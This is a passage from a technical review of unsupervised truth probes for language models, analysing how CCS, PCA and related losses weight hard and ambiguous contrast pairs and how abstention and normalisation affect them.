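A more basic difficulty is that probes may not transfer from simple to compound sentences. *CCS on compound sentences* reports about 500 evaluations on compounds built from TruthfulQA answers. On Llama 2 70B, probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to keep their performance on compounds, and probes trained on compounds were unlikely to keep theirs on simple sentences. Llama 3 70B showed some transfer. The orientation, meaning which side of the probe counts as true, is only one bit, so many slightly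 informative conjunctions could together determine it, but only if the probe does not make the same mistake on most of them.

ICM uses the meaning of the words "True" and "False" to choose between a labeling and its opposite. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* illustrates this with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking software tests. Requiring opposite claims to have opposite labels reduces the 16 possible labelings to four. Mutual predictability then favours the two that give the same label to the claims favouring honesty and correct code. Of these two, the model gives a higher probability to the one that labels those claims "True". ICM therefore relies partly on the model's own answers, which CCS was meant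 to avoid, though in principle those answers only have to be right often enough to choose between the two labelings.

*A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* uses a method called Glia to try to orient a probe before its unsupervised training begins, since the starting point determines which of the two mirror-image solutions training reaches. Glia first trains the probe briefly on the activations of the answer words alone, for example with "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 0. For tasks with worked examples in the prompt, it also trains on those examples and their labels, so only its tests on reviews are fully unsupervised. The table compares this pretraining with choosing the orientation from test labels. It gives F1 scores in percent, which combine the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of positive examples it finds.

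| Model and orientation method | Reviews | Contracts | Legal issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, test labels | 95.7 | 93.1 | 88.1 |
| Mistral 7B, pretraining | 95.5 | 93.4 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, test labels | 95.5 | 79.8 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, pretraining | 95.5 | 75.9 | 51.2 |
| DeBERTa, test labels | 95.3 | 72.0 | 49.9 |
| DeBERTa, pretraining | 95.2 | 60.4 | 46.3 |

Pretraining works almost perfectly on reviews and with Mistral 7B, but on legal issues it lowers Llama 3 8B's score by 27 points. The activation of "positive" on its own may not lie on the same side as those of reviews for which "positive" is the right answer. Too little pretraining leaves the orientation random, and too much slowly degrades the probe. The experiments used 32 passes for the Mistral models, 64 for the Llama models and 1,024 for DeBERTa, and these numbers are hard to choose without labels.

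## How a loss weights hard and ambiguous examples

Two losses can label some of the same pairs differently because they differ in how much each pair influences the direction. PCA on differences gives the most influence to pairs that the direction already separates widely, while CCS gives the most to pairs close to the boundary. Hard and ambiguous pairs both have small margins, so they have more influence under CCS.

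### How strongly each pair pulls

Take a loss that depends only on the margins $m_i = |\theta \cdot d_i|$ and falls as they grow, and let $\ell(m)$ be the contribution of one pair. Differentiating the average loss gives the direction in which gradient descent moves $\theta$:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(m_i)\, s_i d_i, \qquad w(m) = -\ell'(m),$$

where $s_i$ is the sign of $\theta \cdot d_i$. Each displacement, turned to point to the same side as $\theta$, pulls on $\theta$ with strength $w(m_i)$. This strength is the weight of the pair, and it equals the size of the loss's slope at the pair's margin. It has nothing to do with the numbers in $\theta$, which also go by the name of weights. If $\theta$ has a fixed length, the best direction is parallel to the sum on the right, so the pairs with large weights largely determine it.

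The table gives the weights for five losses at four margins. They are calculations from the formulas, not measurements on trained probes.

| Loss | Formula | Margin 0 | Margin 2 | Margin 4 | Margin 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared displacement (PCA) | $-m^2$ | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Absolute displacement | $-m$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1 - m)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
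| CCS, symmetric pairs | $\sigma(-m/2)^2$ | 0.125 | 0.053 | 0.013 | 0.0003 |

Only the proportions within a row matter, because multiplying a whole loss by a constant doesn't change its best direction. PCA's weight grows with the margin and is zero when the margin is zero. Absolute displacement weights all pairs equally. The other three losses give more weight to pairs with small margins, and the hinge loss gives no weight to pairs whose margin exceeds 1.

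The last row assumes that $b = 0$ and that the two activations of a pair have opposite scores, $z$ and $-z$. The two probabilities then add up to one, so the consistency term is zero and the loss is the confidence term alone, $\sigma(-|z|)^2$. The size of its slope is

$$2\,\sigma(-|z|)^2\,\sigma(|z|),$$

which is about 0.25, 0.106, 0.025 and 0.0006 at $|z| = 0$, 1, 2 and 4. The margin of such a pair is $2|z|$, so the slopes per unit of margin, as listed in the table, are half as large. A pair on the boundary has almost 400 times the weight of a pair with $|z| = 4$. At large margins, the CCS and logistic weights both approach $e^{-m}$, so the two losses treat easy pairs almost identically.

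Asymmetric pairs have less influence on the margin. The question about 7,919, with scores of 2.2 and 1.8, has a margin of 0.4. Under the version of CCS with the symmetric confidence term, the slope of its loss with respect to the margin is about 0.03, compared with 0.11 for a symmetric pair with the same margin. The slope with respect to the midpoint is about 0.30, so the pair's main effect is to move the midpoint towards zero.

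The logistic and hinge losses normally need labels. Without them, the probe has to use the side on which each pair currently lies as its label. In supervised training, a misclassified example has a large weight and pulls the probe towards classifying it correctly. In unlabelled training, no example counts as misclassified, so the loss pushes each pair further to the side it is already on.

### Squared and absolute displacement

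Markopoulos, Kundu and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient L1-Norm Principal-Component Analysis via Bit Flipping*, explain that ordinary PCA is fragile because it weights each point by its squared size, so a few corrupted points can change the main direction. *A Generalization of Principal Component Analysis* (2019) describes a family of alternatives that maximise the sum of $|\theta \cdot d_i|^p$. In this family, a pair with margin $m$ gets weight $p\,m^{p-1}$, so $p = 2$ is PCA, $p = 1$ weights all pairs equally, and values in between favour large margins less than PCA does.

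The case $p = 1$ is also a search over labels. The absolute value of a number is the larger of the number and its negative, so

$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = 1} \sum_i |\theta \cdot d_i| \;=\; \max_{s_1, \dots, s_n = \pm 1} \Bigl\lVert \sum_i s_i d_i \Bigr\rVert.$$

Solving the right side means finding the label assignment that makes the sum of the displacements as long as possible, and the best $\theta$ points along that sum. Finding a direction and finding labels are therefore the same problem for this loss.

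An exhaustive search would have to try $2^n$ assignments. A faster method, which Markopoulos and colleagues credit to earlier work, alternates between labeling each pair by the sign of its score and replacing $\theta$ with the sum of the displacements under those labels. This is a simple form of self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own predictions, and it can stop at an assignment that isn't the best. Markopoulos and colleagues' own method flips one label at a time, choosing the flip that lengthens the sum most, until no flip lengthens it. They report that it often finds the exact optimum, with about as much computation as ordinary PCA.

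*Quantum Annealing for Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2025) describes the absolute version as performing about as well as PCA on clean data and being more resistant to outliers. Neither version shows whether a pair with a very large displacement is an outlier or an unusually clear case of truth.

### The length of the probe

The weights in CCS depend on the length of $\theta$. A longer $\theta$ scales up every score, which moves all the pairs further along the curve in the last row of the table. Larger activations have the same effect, so a $\theta$ of length one can weight pairs differently in different models.

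When $\theta$ is short, all the scores are close to zero, where the sigmoid is nearly a straight line. For symmetric pairs, the loss is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{|z|}{4}.$$

The average loss is lowest along the direction with the largest mean absolute displacement. If every $|z|$ is below 0.1, the examples' weights differ by only about 5%.

The same result holds for asymmetric pairs under the original confidence term. That term depends on the lower of the two scores, which equals the midpoint's score minus half the margin. Normalisation makes the midpoint scores average zero, so the average lower score depends only on the margins. The symmetric confidence term instead depends on the score furthest from zero. That score's distance from zero is the midpoint's distance from zero plus half the margin, so the term also rewards directions along which the midpoints are widely spread,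 for example because the questions cover different topics.

The consistency term counteracts this, but it is weak when $\theta$ is short. When both scores are near zero, the term is approximately one sixteenth of the square of their sum. Doubling the length of $\theta$ doubles the reward for displacement and quadruples this penalty. Fry and colleagues argued that CCS should trade displacements against midpoints for any fixed length of $\theta$. The approximation also shows this trade-off, but the balance depends on the length.

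When $\theta$ is long, the loss of a symmetric pair is approximately $e^{-2|z|}$, and the pairs with the smallest margins outweigh all the others. When $\theta$ has length one, a pair with $|z| = 1$ has about four times the weight of a pair with $|z| = 2$. If $\theta$ becomes ten times as long, the ratio between the same two pairs grows to nearly 500 million. The direction with the lowest loss is then practically the one with the largest minimum margin.

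Logistic regression with labels shows the same transition during training. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that, on perfectly separable data with no penalty on the length of $\theta$, gradient descent lengthens $\theta$ while turning it towards the direction with the largest minimum margin. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) extends the analysis to other losses with exponential tails. Gadetsky and colleagues used the 2017 result to analyse TURTLE.

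CCS also has an exponential tail, but these theorems don't cover it directly, because its labels can change as $\theta$ changes direction. They do suggest that the weighting depends on when training stops. Soudry and colleagues found that the direction of $\theta$ converges very slowly. Its length grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the length reached after 1,000 steps doubles only after about a million steps in total. Training may therefore stop long before the smallest margins dominate, even if the labels of the training pairs have stopped changing.

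Regularisation also keeps the weights on examples more even. Roger commented on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that CCS and his label search look like margin maximisation. This fits the case where $\theta$ is long, but he regularised his own probes strongly, which pushes a linear classifier towards a large average margin instead of a large minimum one.

Contrastive learning controls the same trade-off with a setting called temperature. It trains a model to give similar representations to two views of the same image and different representations to different images. The loss divides all similarity scores by the temperature, so a low temperature corresponds to a long $\theta$. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) shows that lowering the temperature makes the loss concentrate on the images that are hardest to tell apart.

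### Why CCS can still favour high-variance directions

Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence term draws CCS towards directions along which activations vary most. Any loss that falls as margins grow favours directions with larger scores. The confidence term can do this while still giving more weight to pairs with small margins, because those weights only compare pairs along a single direction.

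To see how the two effects combine, suppose all pairs are symmetric. Along direction A, every pair has $|z| = 1$. Along direction B, four out of five pairs have $|z| = 4$ and the rest have $|z| = 0$. The table gives the average CCS loss for two lengths of $\theta$.

| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared score | 1 | 12.8 |
| Loss at length 1 | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| Loss at length 2 | 0.014 | 0.050 |

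When $\theta$ has length 1, B has the lower loss even though it fails to separate a fifth of the pairs. Doubling the length greatly reduces the loss along A but hardly changes it along B, because the pairs at zero stay at zero and account for nearly all of B's loss. A has the lower loss once the length exceeds about 1.25.

The pull towards high variance is therefore strongest when a fixed length, regularisation, early stopping or large midpoints keep $\theta$ short. Even when $\theta$ can grow freely, early training steps move it towards directions with large displacements, because each pair's pull is its weight multiplied by its displacement. The exception is when the pairs with large displacements have very small weights.

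This explanation is a derivation. It agrees with Schouten and Bloem's finding that probes trained only on the confidence term resemble the first principal component, but they did not test a range of lengths. Their CCS probes with $\theta$ fixed at length one matched ordinary CCS to within a point, but only on datasets where CCS already worked reliably, so the length could make little difference there.

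### Five pairs in a plane

A small invented example shows how the weighting can change a label. One pair has displacement (4, 0) and four pairs have displacement (0, 1). These displacements are perpendicular, so without labels we can't tell whether the large pair should have the same label as the small ones. We assume it does. The table shows the best unit vector for each of four losses, as an angle from the horizontal axis. The last column gives the score of a new pair with displacement (1, −0.4).

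| Loss | Best angle | Margin of the large pair | Margin of each small pair | Score of the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on differences | 0° | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute displacement | 45° | 2.83 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Logistic, length 1 | about 64° | 1.78 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Largest minimum margin | 76° | 0.97 | 0.97 | −0.15 |

For a direction at angle $\alpha$, the large pair has a margin of $4\cos\alpha$ and each of the four small pairs has a margin of $\sin\alpha$. PCA maximises $16\cos^2\alpha + 4\sin^2\alpha$, which is greatest at 0°, where the small pairs have margins of zero and the probe can't label them. Mean absolute displacement maximises $4\cos\alpha + 4\sin\alpha$, which is greatest at 45° because the large pair has the same weight as the four small pairs combined. The minimum margin is largest where $4\cos\alpha = \sin\alpha$, at about 76°.

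The new pair changes label when the angle passes about 68°. Only the direction with the largest minimum margin is past that angle, so it gives the new pair a different label from the other three directions.

If all the pairs are symmetric, CCS alone covers much of this range. Its best angle is close to 45° when $\theta$ is very short, about 60° at length 1 and about 74° at length 10. The new pair's label changes when the length reaches about 2.3, so two CCS probes could agree on all five training pairs and disagree on the new one just because one trained for longer.

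The best direction depends on what the four small pairs are. They may be hard facts, with truth represented along the vertical axis, in which case the steepest of the four directions is best. They may also be questions like the one about hot dogs, with a vertical axis that reflects how formal an answer sounds, in which case the horizontal direction is best. The displacements are the same either way, so no choice of weighting can distinguish the two cases.

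### What experiments show about weighting

No study seems to have set out to vary the weighting alone, but a few experiments come close.

Fry and colleagues tested two losses based on the size of displacements. Let $\mu$ be the average margin along a direction of length one and $\sigma_m$ the standard deviation of the margins. Their Mean Absolute loss is

$$L_{\text{MA}} = (1 - \lambda)\,\mu + \lambda\,\sigma_m.$$

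The Square Mean Root loss replaces $\mu$ with $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i (\theta \cdot d_i)^2}$, which is usually called the root mean square. The Mean Absolute loss averaged 73.6% accuracy over the same models and datasets as before, PCA 73.1%, the Square Mean Root loss 72.6%, and CCS 71.1%.

The printed formulas have a sign error. Minimising $L_{\text{MA}}$ as written favours directions with small displacements, which would make the probe nearly useless. The reported accuracies make sense only if the first term has a minus sign, so that larger displacements lower the loss. With this correction and $\lambda = 0$, minimising the Mean Absolute loss maximises the mean absolute displacement, and the Square Mean Root loss has the same best direction as PCA.

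With the UnifiedQA encoder, the search for the best $\lambda$ returned zero for both losses on two datasets, so the two probes differed only in how they weighted the pairs. On BoolQ, the absolute version scored 79.0% and the squared version 79.3%, a difference of one question in 400. On AG News, both scored 52.8%, barely better than guessing. This is the most direct comparison of weightings available, and it shows almost no difference, but the probes worked on only one of the two datasets.

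Larger values of $\lambda$ favour small margins. With the corrected sign, the weight of a pair is proportional to

$$(1 - \lambda) - \lambda\,\frac{m_i - \mu}{\sigma_m}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, a pair with an average margin has a weight of 0.5, and a pair one standard deviation above the average has a weight of zero. Pairs with larger margins have negative weights, so the loss favors reducing their margins. In the five-pair example, this setting gives an angle of 76°, which is also the angle that maximizes the smallest margin.

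The search, which used labels, chose a $\lambda$ above 0.5 for the Mean Absolute loss in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Giving small margins more weight therefore often helped on the training data, but the average test accuracy was only half a point above PCA's. On Amazon reviews with the UnifiedQA decoder, the search chose $\lambda = 0.69$ and the probe scored 60.5%, which was below PCA (76.8%), CCS (94.0%) and even the average for random directions (63.6%).

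These experiments also show limits to the approximation for short probes. The directions found with the Mean Absolute loss had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the CCS probes, and only 0.03 on BoolQ with the UnifiedQA encoder, where $\lambda$ was zero. The similarity should have been much higher, at least where $\lambda$ was zero, if CCS had simply maximised mean absolute displacement. In these experiments, the consistency term evidently had a strong effect on the direction of trained CCS probes.

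In PCA on differences, a pair's influence depends on the length of its displacement as well as its direction, so a few long displacements could dominate. To test the effect of this weighting, Vicidomini rescaled every displacement to length one and refitted the direction on four models. The table gives the cosine similarity between the new and original directions.

| Model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
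| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.984 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.974 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.966 |

These values correspond to angles of about 10° to 15°. The AUROC on held-out pairs rose slightly on every model, by at most 0.016, so long displacements didn't determine the result. Long sentences didn't either, because displacement length had only a weak negative correlation with sentence length (−0.12 to −0.23).

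In the five-pair example, the same rescaling would shrink the large displacement to (1, 0). The four small ones would then outweigh it, and the best angle for PCA would jump from 0° to 90°. The small effect in Vicidomini's data suggests that long and short displacements there point in similar directions. This is plausible for closely matched pairs of factual statements, but it might not hold for a more mixed dataset.

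Rescaling also removes only part of PCA's bias toward pairs with large margins. Once all displacements have length one, the margin is the cosine of the angle between the displacement and $\theta$, and the weight is still proportional to the margin. A hard pair whose displacement mostly reflects something other than truth therefore still has little influence. The test rules out one cause of uneven weighting, but doesn't compare PCA with a loss that gives more weight to small margins.

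A third experiment changed the penalty for pairs that fit badly. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, proposed Contrast Consistent Reflection, which treats the probe as a mirror. It reflects the "No" activation through the plane perpendicular to $\theta$ and measures how far the result lies from the "Yes" activation. With $x_i$ and $y_i$ as the two scores and $\theta$ of length one, this distance works out as

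$$r_i = \sqrt{\lVert d_i \rVert^2 + 4 x_i y_i}.$$

The length $r_i$ is smallest when the scores are large and opposite in sign. The loss is the average of $r_i$. If it used $r_i^2$ instead, the first term would be a constant and the loss would reduce to the sum of the products $x_i y_i$, the difference form that Schouten and Bloem later solved exactly. Using $r_i$ multiplies the influence of each product by a factor proportional to $1/r_i$, so a pair has less influence if its activations differ in many ways that $\theta$ doesn't capture.

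Schouten and colleagues report that their method converges more reliably than CCS but otherwise behaves and performs similarly. CCS also has a sigmoid and separate consistency and confidence terms, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the weighting. Comparing the distance with its square would isolate it. The ranking experiments by Stoehr and colleagues do not isolate it either, because the version with a hinge-like margin loss also used different prompts.

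### The case for weighting small margins

Easy pairs often fail to distinguish truth from features that accompany it. If the true answer is also the more pleasant one in every easy pair, truth and pleasantness separate the answers equally well. Only pairs in which the true answer is not the more pleasant one can show which feature a probe follows, and a probe that follows pleasantness may give these pairs small margins.

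COPA, the dataset on which Schouten and Bloem found a sentiment direction, contains examples of this. In one question, someone pushed the gas pedal, and the options are that the car accelerated or that its door opened. The answer is obvious, but neither option is more pleasant than the other, and they scored only 0.04 and 0.33 along the sentiment direction. In another question, someone finishes a page of a book and then either turns to the next page or rips it out. Those options scored 3.06 and −3.49.

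The gas pedal question has a margin of 0.29, and the book question has a margin of 6.55. Squared displacement gives the book question about 23 times the weight of the gas pedal question, and the book question contributes about 500 times as much to the total. The gas pedal question is better evidence that the direction isn't tracking the right answer, but it has almost no effect on PCA. A loss with more weight on small margins would penalise the sentiment direction for leaving such questions unresolved.

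However, CCS gives weight to pairs with small margins and still did little better than guessing in most runs on COPA. Emphasising the informative pairs is evidently not enough to find truth when another feature has much larger displacements.

*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* gives some support for concentrating on hard examples. It compared the usual contrastive loss with a simpler one that doesn't concentrate on them, and the simpler one performed much worse. But the training procedure was given which two views came from the same image. A truth probe trained without labels has no information about which side of a hard pair is correct, so training may emphasise the pair while the probe learns the wrong answer.

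### The case against it

Ambiguous pairs can have small margins, just as hard pairs can. If we ignore midpoints, CCS gives the hot dog question, with a margin of 0.4, about nine times the weight of the cats question, with a margin of 4. PCA gives the hot dog question one tenth of the weight of the cats question, which is better because the hot dog question has no right answer.

The CCS weight is also largest at a margin of zero, where the probe has no basis for a label. A pair near zero falls on one side because of small, possibly random differences, and the loss then pushes it further in that direction. Leaving the pair in the middle never gives a lower loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any way of answering the questions with "yes" or "no", however arbitrary, can reach a CCS loss of zero, so the loss does not penalise forced labels as mistakes. If training pushes ambiguous pairs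 far enough from the boundary, a user can no longer recognise them by their low confidence, and Canavan and colleagues found overconfident scores on claims without an objective answer.

Ambiguous pairs distort the direction more when they share a feature, such as political leaning, because their contributions add up. If their displacements point randomly in all directions, their average contribution is the same along every possible $\theta$. But in a small training set, even random displacements can distort the direction, because some directions will separate the ambiguous pairs by chance.

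Maximising the smallest margin is the most vulnerable to ambiguous pairs, because one such pair can change the direction a lot even when all the others are clear. Suppose one of the four small displacements in the example shrinks from (0, 1) to (0, 0.2). The angle with the largest minimum margin rises from 76° to 87°, while the best angle for mean absolute displacement falls only from 45° to 39°.

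The right weighting therefore depends on how many small-margin pairs are hard and how many are ambiguous. More weight on small margins suits a dataset of settled facts that the model knows, while less weight suits a dataset of opinions or of questions beyond the model's knowledge.

### Remedies from learning with few labels

Semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, has the same problem. Researchers in that field and in supervised learning have developed several ways to control how much weight uncertain examples get.

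Entropy minimisation rewards confident predictions by penalising entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is largest at a probability of 0.5. For a single prediction with score $z$ and probability $p = \sigma(z)$, the slope of the entropy with respect to $z$ has size $|z|\,p(1-p)$. This is 0 at $z = 0$, about 0.20 at $|z| = 1$, 0.21 at $|z| = 2$ and 0.07 at $|z| = 4$, with a peak near $|z| = 1.5$. An example exactly on the boundary therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, and moderately uncertain examples contribute the most. This looks like a sensible compromise for truth probes, but apparently no published work has tested it as a replacement for the CCS confidence term. Glia instead maximises entropy. A higher exponent in its confidence term puts more weight on examples with small margins, but comparing Glia with CCS would not isolate the effect of the weighting, because Glia has no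 consistency term.

Self-paced learning starts with the examples that have the lowest loss and adds harder ones as training proceeds. This keeps early mistakes on ambiguous pairs from shaping the direction. But the easy pairs may determine which feature the probe follows before the informative pairs have any influence. In the five-pair example, starting with the large pair gives an angle of 0°, where the probe puts the four small pairs on neither side. In the nearest test, Shrivastava and colleagues tried bootstrapping from confident predictions with prompts, and it made little difference. Self-paced learning has not been tested on linear truth probes.

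Focal loss gives hard examples more weight relative to easy ones. It multiplies the usual classification loss by $(1 - p_t)^\gamma$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, the factor is 0.01 when $p_t$ is 0.9 and 0.16 when it is 0.6. *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026) uses focal loss to detect faked speech, because most recordings become easy during training while a small, confusing group stays near the decision boundary.

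The closest use in language models relies on labels. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trains a small neural network with focal loss to find false statements in a model's output, and masks some tokens according to the language model's own loss to reduce noise. The paper attributes better detection at low false-alarm rates to the combined loss, which has three other terms, so the focal term's contribution is unclear.

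Focal loss may add little to CCS. Without labels, $p_t$ has to be the probability of whichever answer the probe currently scores higher. For a symmetric pair, the CCS loss is then $(1 - p_t)^2$, which is the focal factor at $\gamma = 2$. Multiplying it by another focal factor would strengthen the emphasis CCS already places on uncertain pairs.

Robust losses limit the influence of extreme examples. Researchers have tried some on truth probes, including the Mean Absolute loss and Contrast Consistent Reflection. These losses protect the probe's direction from unusually large displacements, but not from ambiguous pairs, whose displacements along that direction are small.

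Soft labels handle ambiguous pairs by allowing targets between 0 and 1. With a target of 0.5, the usual classification loss has a slope of $p - 0.5$ with respect to the score, so it pulls the score towards zero. Canavan and colleagues used this target for political value claims when they trained their supervised ceiling on a mixture of those claims and maths solutions. Their unsupervised probes had no such target, because using it requires knowing which claims lack an objective answer. Assigning it to the pairs with small margins would not solve this, since hard questions that do have an answer would also receive it.

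Canavan and colleagues also trained probes on a weighted sum of the CCS loss and an ordinary supervised loss on easy comparisons between numbers. The labelled examples can steer the direction towards truth while the unlabelled ones adapt it to the harder task. The supervised loss reduces the influence of ambiguous pairs only indirectly, because it doesn't change their weights relative to other unlabelled pairs for a given $\theta$. These combinations helped only partly with the difficulties they studied.

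## Questions without answers and unbalanced training sets

The confidence term in CCS, the variance in PCA and the margin in a label search all reward decisive answers, which makes sense only if every question has an answer. Normalising the "Yes" and "No" texts separately also assumes that right and wrong claims are about equally common. Burns and colleagues met both conditions in their experiments. They defined the task for questions with "a well-defined answer", balanced the labels, and left questions without a clear-cut answer to future work. Someone searching a large log for rare misbehaviour can't assume that either condition holds.

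### Political claims among maths solutions

Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to GSM8K maths problems, which are right or wrong, with political claims that are neither. The claims came from a collection of typically liberal and conservative statements. GPT-4o mini wrote a question for each one, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and reworded the statements so that none could be objectively right or wrong. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B both kinds of example in the same prompt format, and no method could use information about which examples had an answer.

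A good method would give high scores to right solutions, low scores to wrong ones and intermediate scores to political claims. AUROC on the maths solutions covers only part of this, because it ignores the political scores. Canavan and colleagues therefore also measured relative confidence. If $G$ stands for the scores on GSM8K and $P$ for the scores on political claims, with means $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, relative confidence is

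$$\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}.$$

The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets of scores, so the ratio is the share of that variance due to differences among the maths solutions. The table gives the ratio for four invented probes. In each set, half the examples get each listed score.

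| What the probe does | Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays near zero on politics | 3 and −3 | 1 and −1 | 0.90 |
| Treats both kinds alike | 3 and −3 | 3 and −3 | 0.50 |
| Rates every political claim as false | 3 and −3 | −4 only | 0.53 |
| Sorts by topic | 5 and 3 | −3 and −5 | 0.03 |

For the first probe, the variances are 9 and 1 and the means are equal, so the ratio is 4.5/(4.5 + 0.5). The last probe could still have a perfect AUROC on maths if the correct solutions are the ones that score 5. Relative confidence doesn't depend on whether the maths answers are correct, so neither AUROC nor relative confidence is enough alone.

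Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on maths, but no method without labels for the task reached a relative confidence of 60%. This includes "easy-to-hard" methods, which learn from labelled examples of an easier task, here comparing numbers. A method that can't distinguish the two kinds of question gets 50%, so 60% is a low threshold. If the mean scores for both kinds are equal, reaching 60% requires the maths scores to spread only about 22% more widely than the political ones.

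CCS failed by separating the maths examples from the political ones. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but was overconfident about politics. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, add that bootstrapped prompting classified all the liberal answers as correct.

Normalisation may contribute to the failure of CCS. Suppose the average displacement before normalisation is $u$ for maths and $v$ for politics, because the appended word affects the two kinds of text differently. If both kinds are equally common, normalisation subtracts $(u+v)/2$ from every displacement. This leaves an average of $(u-v)/2$ for maths and $-(u-v)/2$ for politics. The pairs then form two opposite groups, which is the pattern CCS searches for. Normalising each source separately would remove this pattern, but that requires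 knowing which source each example comes from.

Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is unrealistic and that some methods sorted by source because the sources differed so much. A dataset whose kinds of question were more alike might not have this problem. Bootstrapping's overconfidence is harder to dismiss, because liberal and conservative answers came from the same source and the method still classified one group as correct.

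### A target of one half

The supervised ceiling for this task was the probe with a target of 0.5 for political claims. Its loss was the usual cross-entropy,

$$-t\log p - (1-t)\log(1-p),$$

where $t$ is the target. When $t = 0.5$, the loss is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.69. A score of 3, which corresponds to $p = 0.95$, raises it to 1.55. CCS has the opposite preference. The corresponding ceiling for prompting used worked examples in which the political claims had the label "indeterminate".

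Canavan and colleagues use the supervised probe as their example of good performance on this task, so a linear probe can give intermediate scores to political claims and still rank maths solutions. But they trained it on the same mixture they tested it on, so it may have learned that political text gets a score near zero. That would not help it abstain on a maths problem that is too hard for the model.

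### What a loss would need in order to abstain

The obvious change to an unsupervised loss is to penalize abstaining less. Suppose the loss for a symmetric pair is a constant penalty of 0.1 if the probe leaves the pair undecided, and the normal confidence term otherwise. The probe then minimizes its loss by abstaining whenever the scores are within about 0.77 of zero. However, increasing the length of $\theta$ moves scores out of this range without changing any answer, so the length has to be fixed. The penalty also determines how many pairs the probe leaves undecided, and choosing it well requires some idea of how many questions have no answer.

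Lowering the penalty for abstaining also doesn't help with ambiguous questions that have large margins. For example, the liberal and conservative answers differ clearly in a way unrelated to truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem with claims about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tested supervised probes on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

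Their two-way probes were trained only on true and false statements, but could abstain. Conformal prediction turned each score into a set of plausible labels, and a statement counted as "neither" unless the set contained exactly one label. But the probes still often confidently labelled statements about invented entities as true or false. Probes also trained on examples labelled "neither" did much better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the models encode a third signal, distinct from true and false. They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites, so the middle of a single truth axis may be the wrong place to look for claims that are neither.

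These probes scored single statements, not contrast pairs. Invented names also differ from political opinions and hard questions, and the probes may partly detect that the names are unfamiliar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for tests with more natural examples.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) gives further evidence that models represent whether a question has an answer. Each candidate direction is the difference between the average activations on answerable and unanswerable questions, and the paper chooses among them by how they change the model's behaviour. The chosen direction transferred to other datasets better than the strongest competing method, which did slightly better on the dataset it was trained on. Shifting activations along the direction also made the model abstain. Finding it required labels, but only for whether each question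 is answerable, which someone may know without knowing the answer.

One could try to design a loss that uses the third signal without labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "neither" as too little support for both a claim and its negation. In CCS, this would mean low values for both $p^+$ and $p^-$. But the consistency term penalises this, so values of 0.1 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.65, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. If the loss penalised the sum only when it exceeded one, both values could be low, but a probe that outputs 0 for every text would then have zero loss. To prevent this, the loss would have to limit how often the probe abstains, which again requires an estimate of how many questions have answers.

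### How normalisation can remove truth

The training set needs a balance of correct and wrong claims because of how normalisation removes the effect of the appended word. If every claim is wrong, every text ending in "Yes" is false and every text ending in "No" is true. The average difference between the two groups then contains both the effect of the word and the effect of truth, and subtracting each group's average removes both.

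Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues point out that no linear classifier with a convex loss can then learn to do better than chance at telling the two groups apart. To see why, let $\ell$ be a convex loss that falls as a text's score moves towards the correct side. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. For the "No" texts, whose scores should be high, this gives

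$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell(\theta\cdot\tilde\phi_i^- + b) \;\ge\; \ell\Bigl(\theta\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\tilde\phi_i^- + b\Bigr) = \ell(b),$$

because the normalised activations average zero. In the same way, the average loss on the "Yes" texts is at least $\ell(-b)$. Neither bound depends on $\theta$, and setting $\theta = 0$ reaches both. The best probe therefore ignores the activations.

For instance, suppose half the texts in each group have a score of 1 and half have a score of −1. The logistic loss is 0.81, compared with 0.69 for a probe whose weights are all zero. *LEACE* (2023), a paper about erasing concepts from activations, proves the general version of this result. It also proves the converse for cross-entropy, that the groups must have equal averages if no linear classifier beats a constant guess. LEACE equalises the averages to hide a concept from linear classifiers. CCS normalisation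 unintentionally hides truth in the same way when the dataset is completely one-sided.

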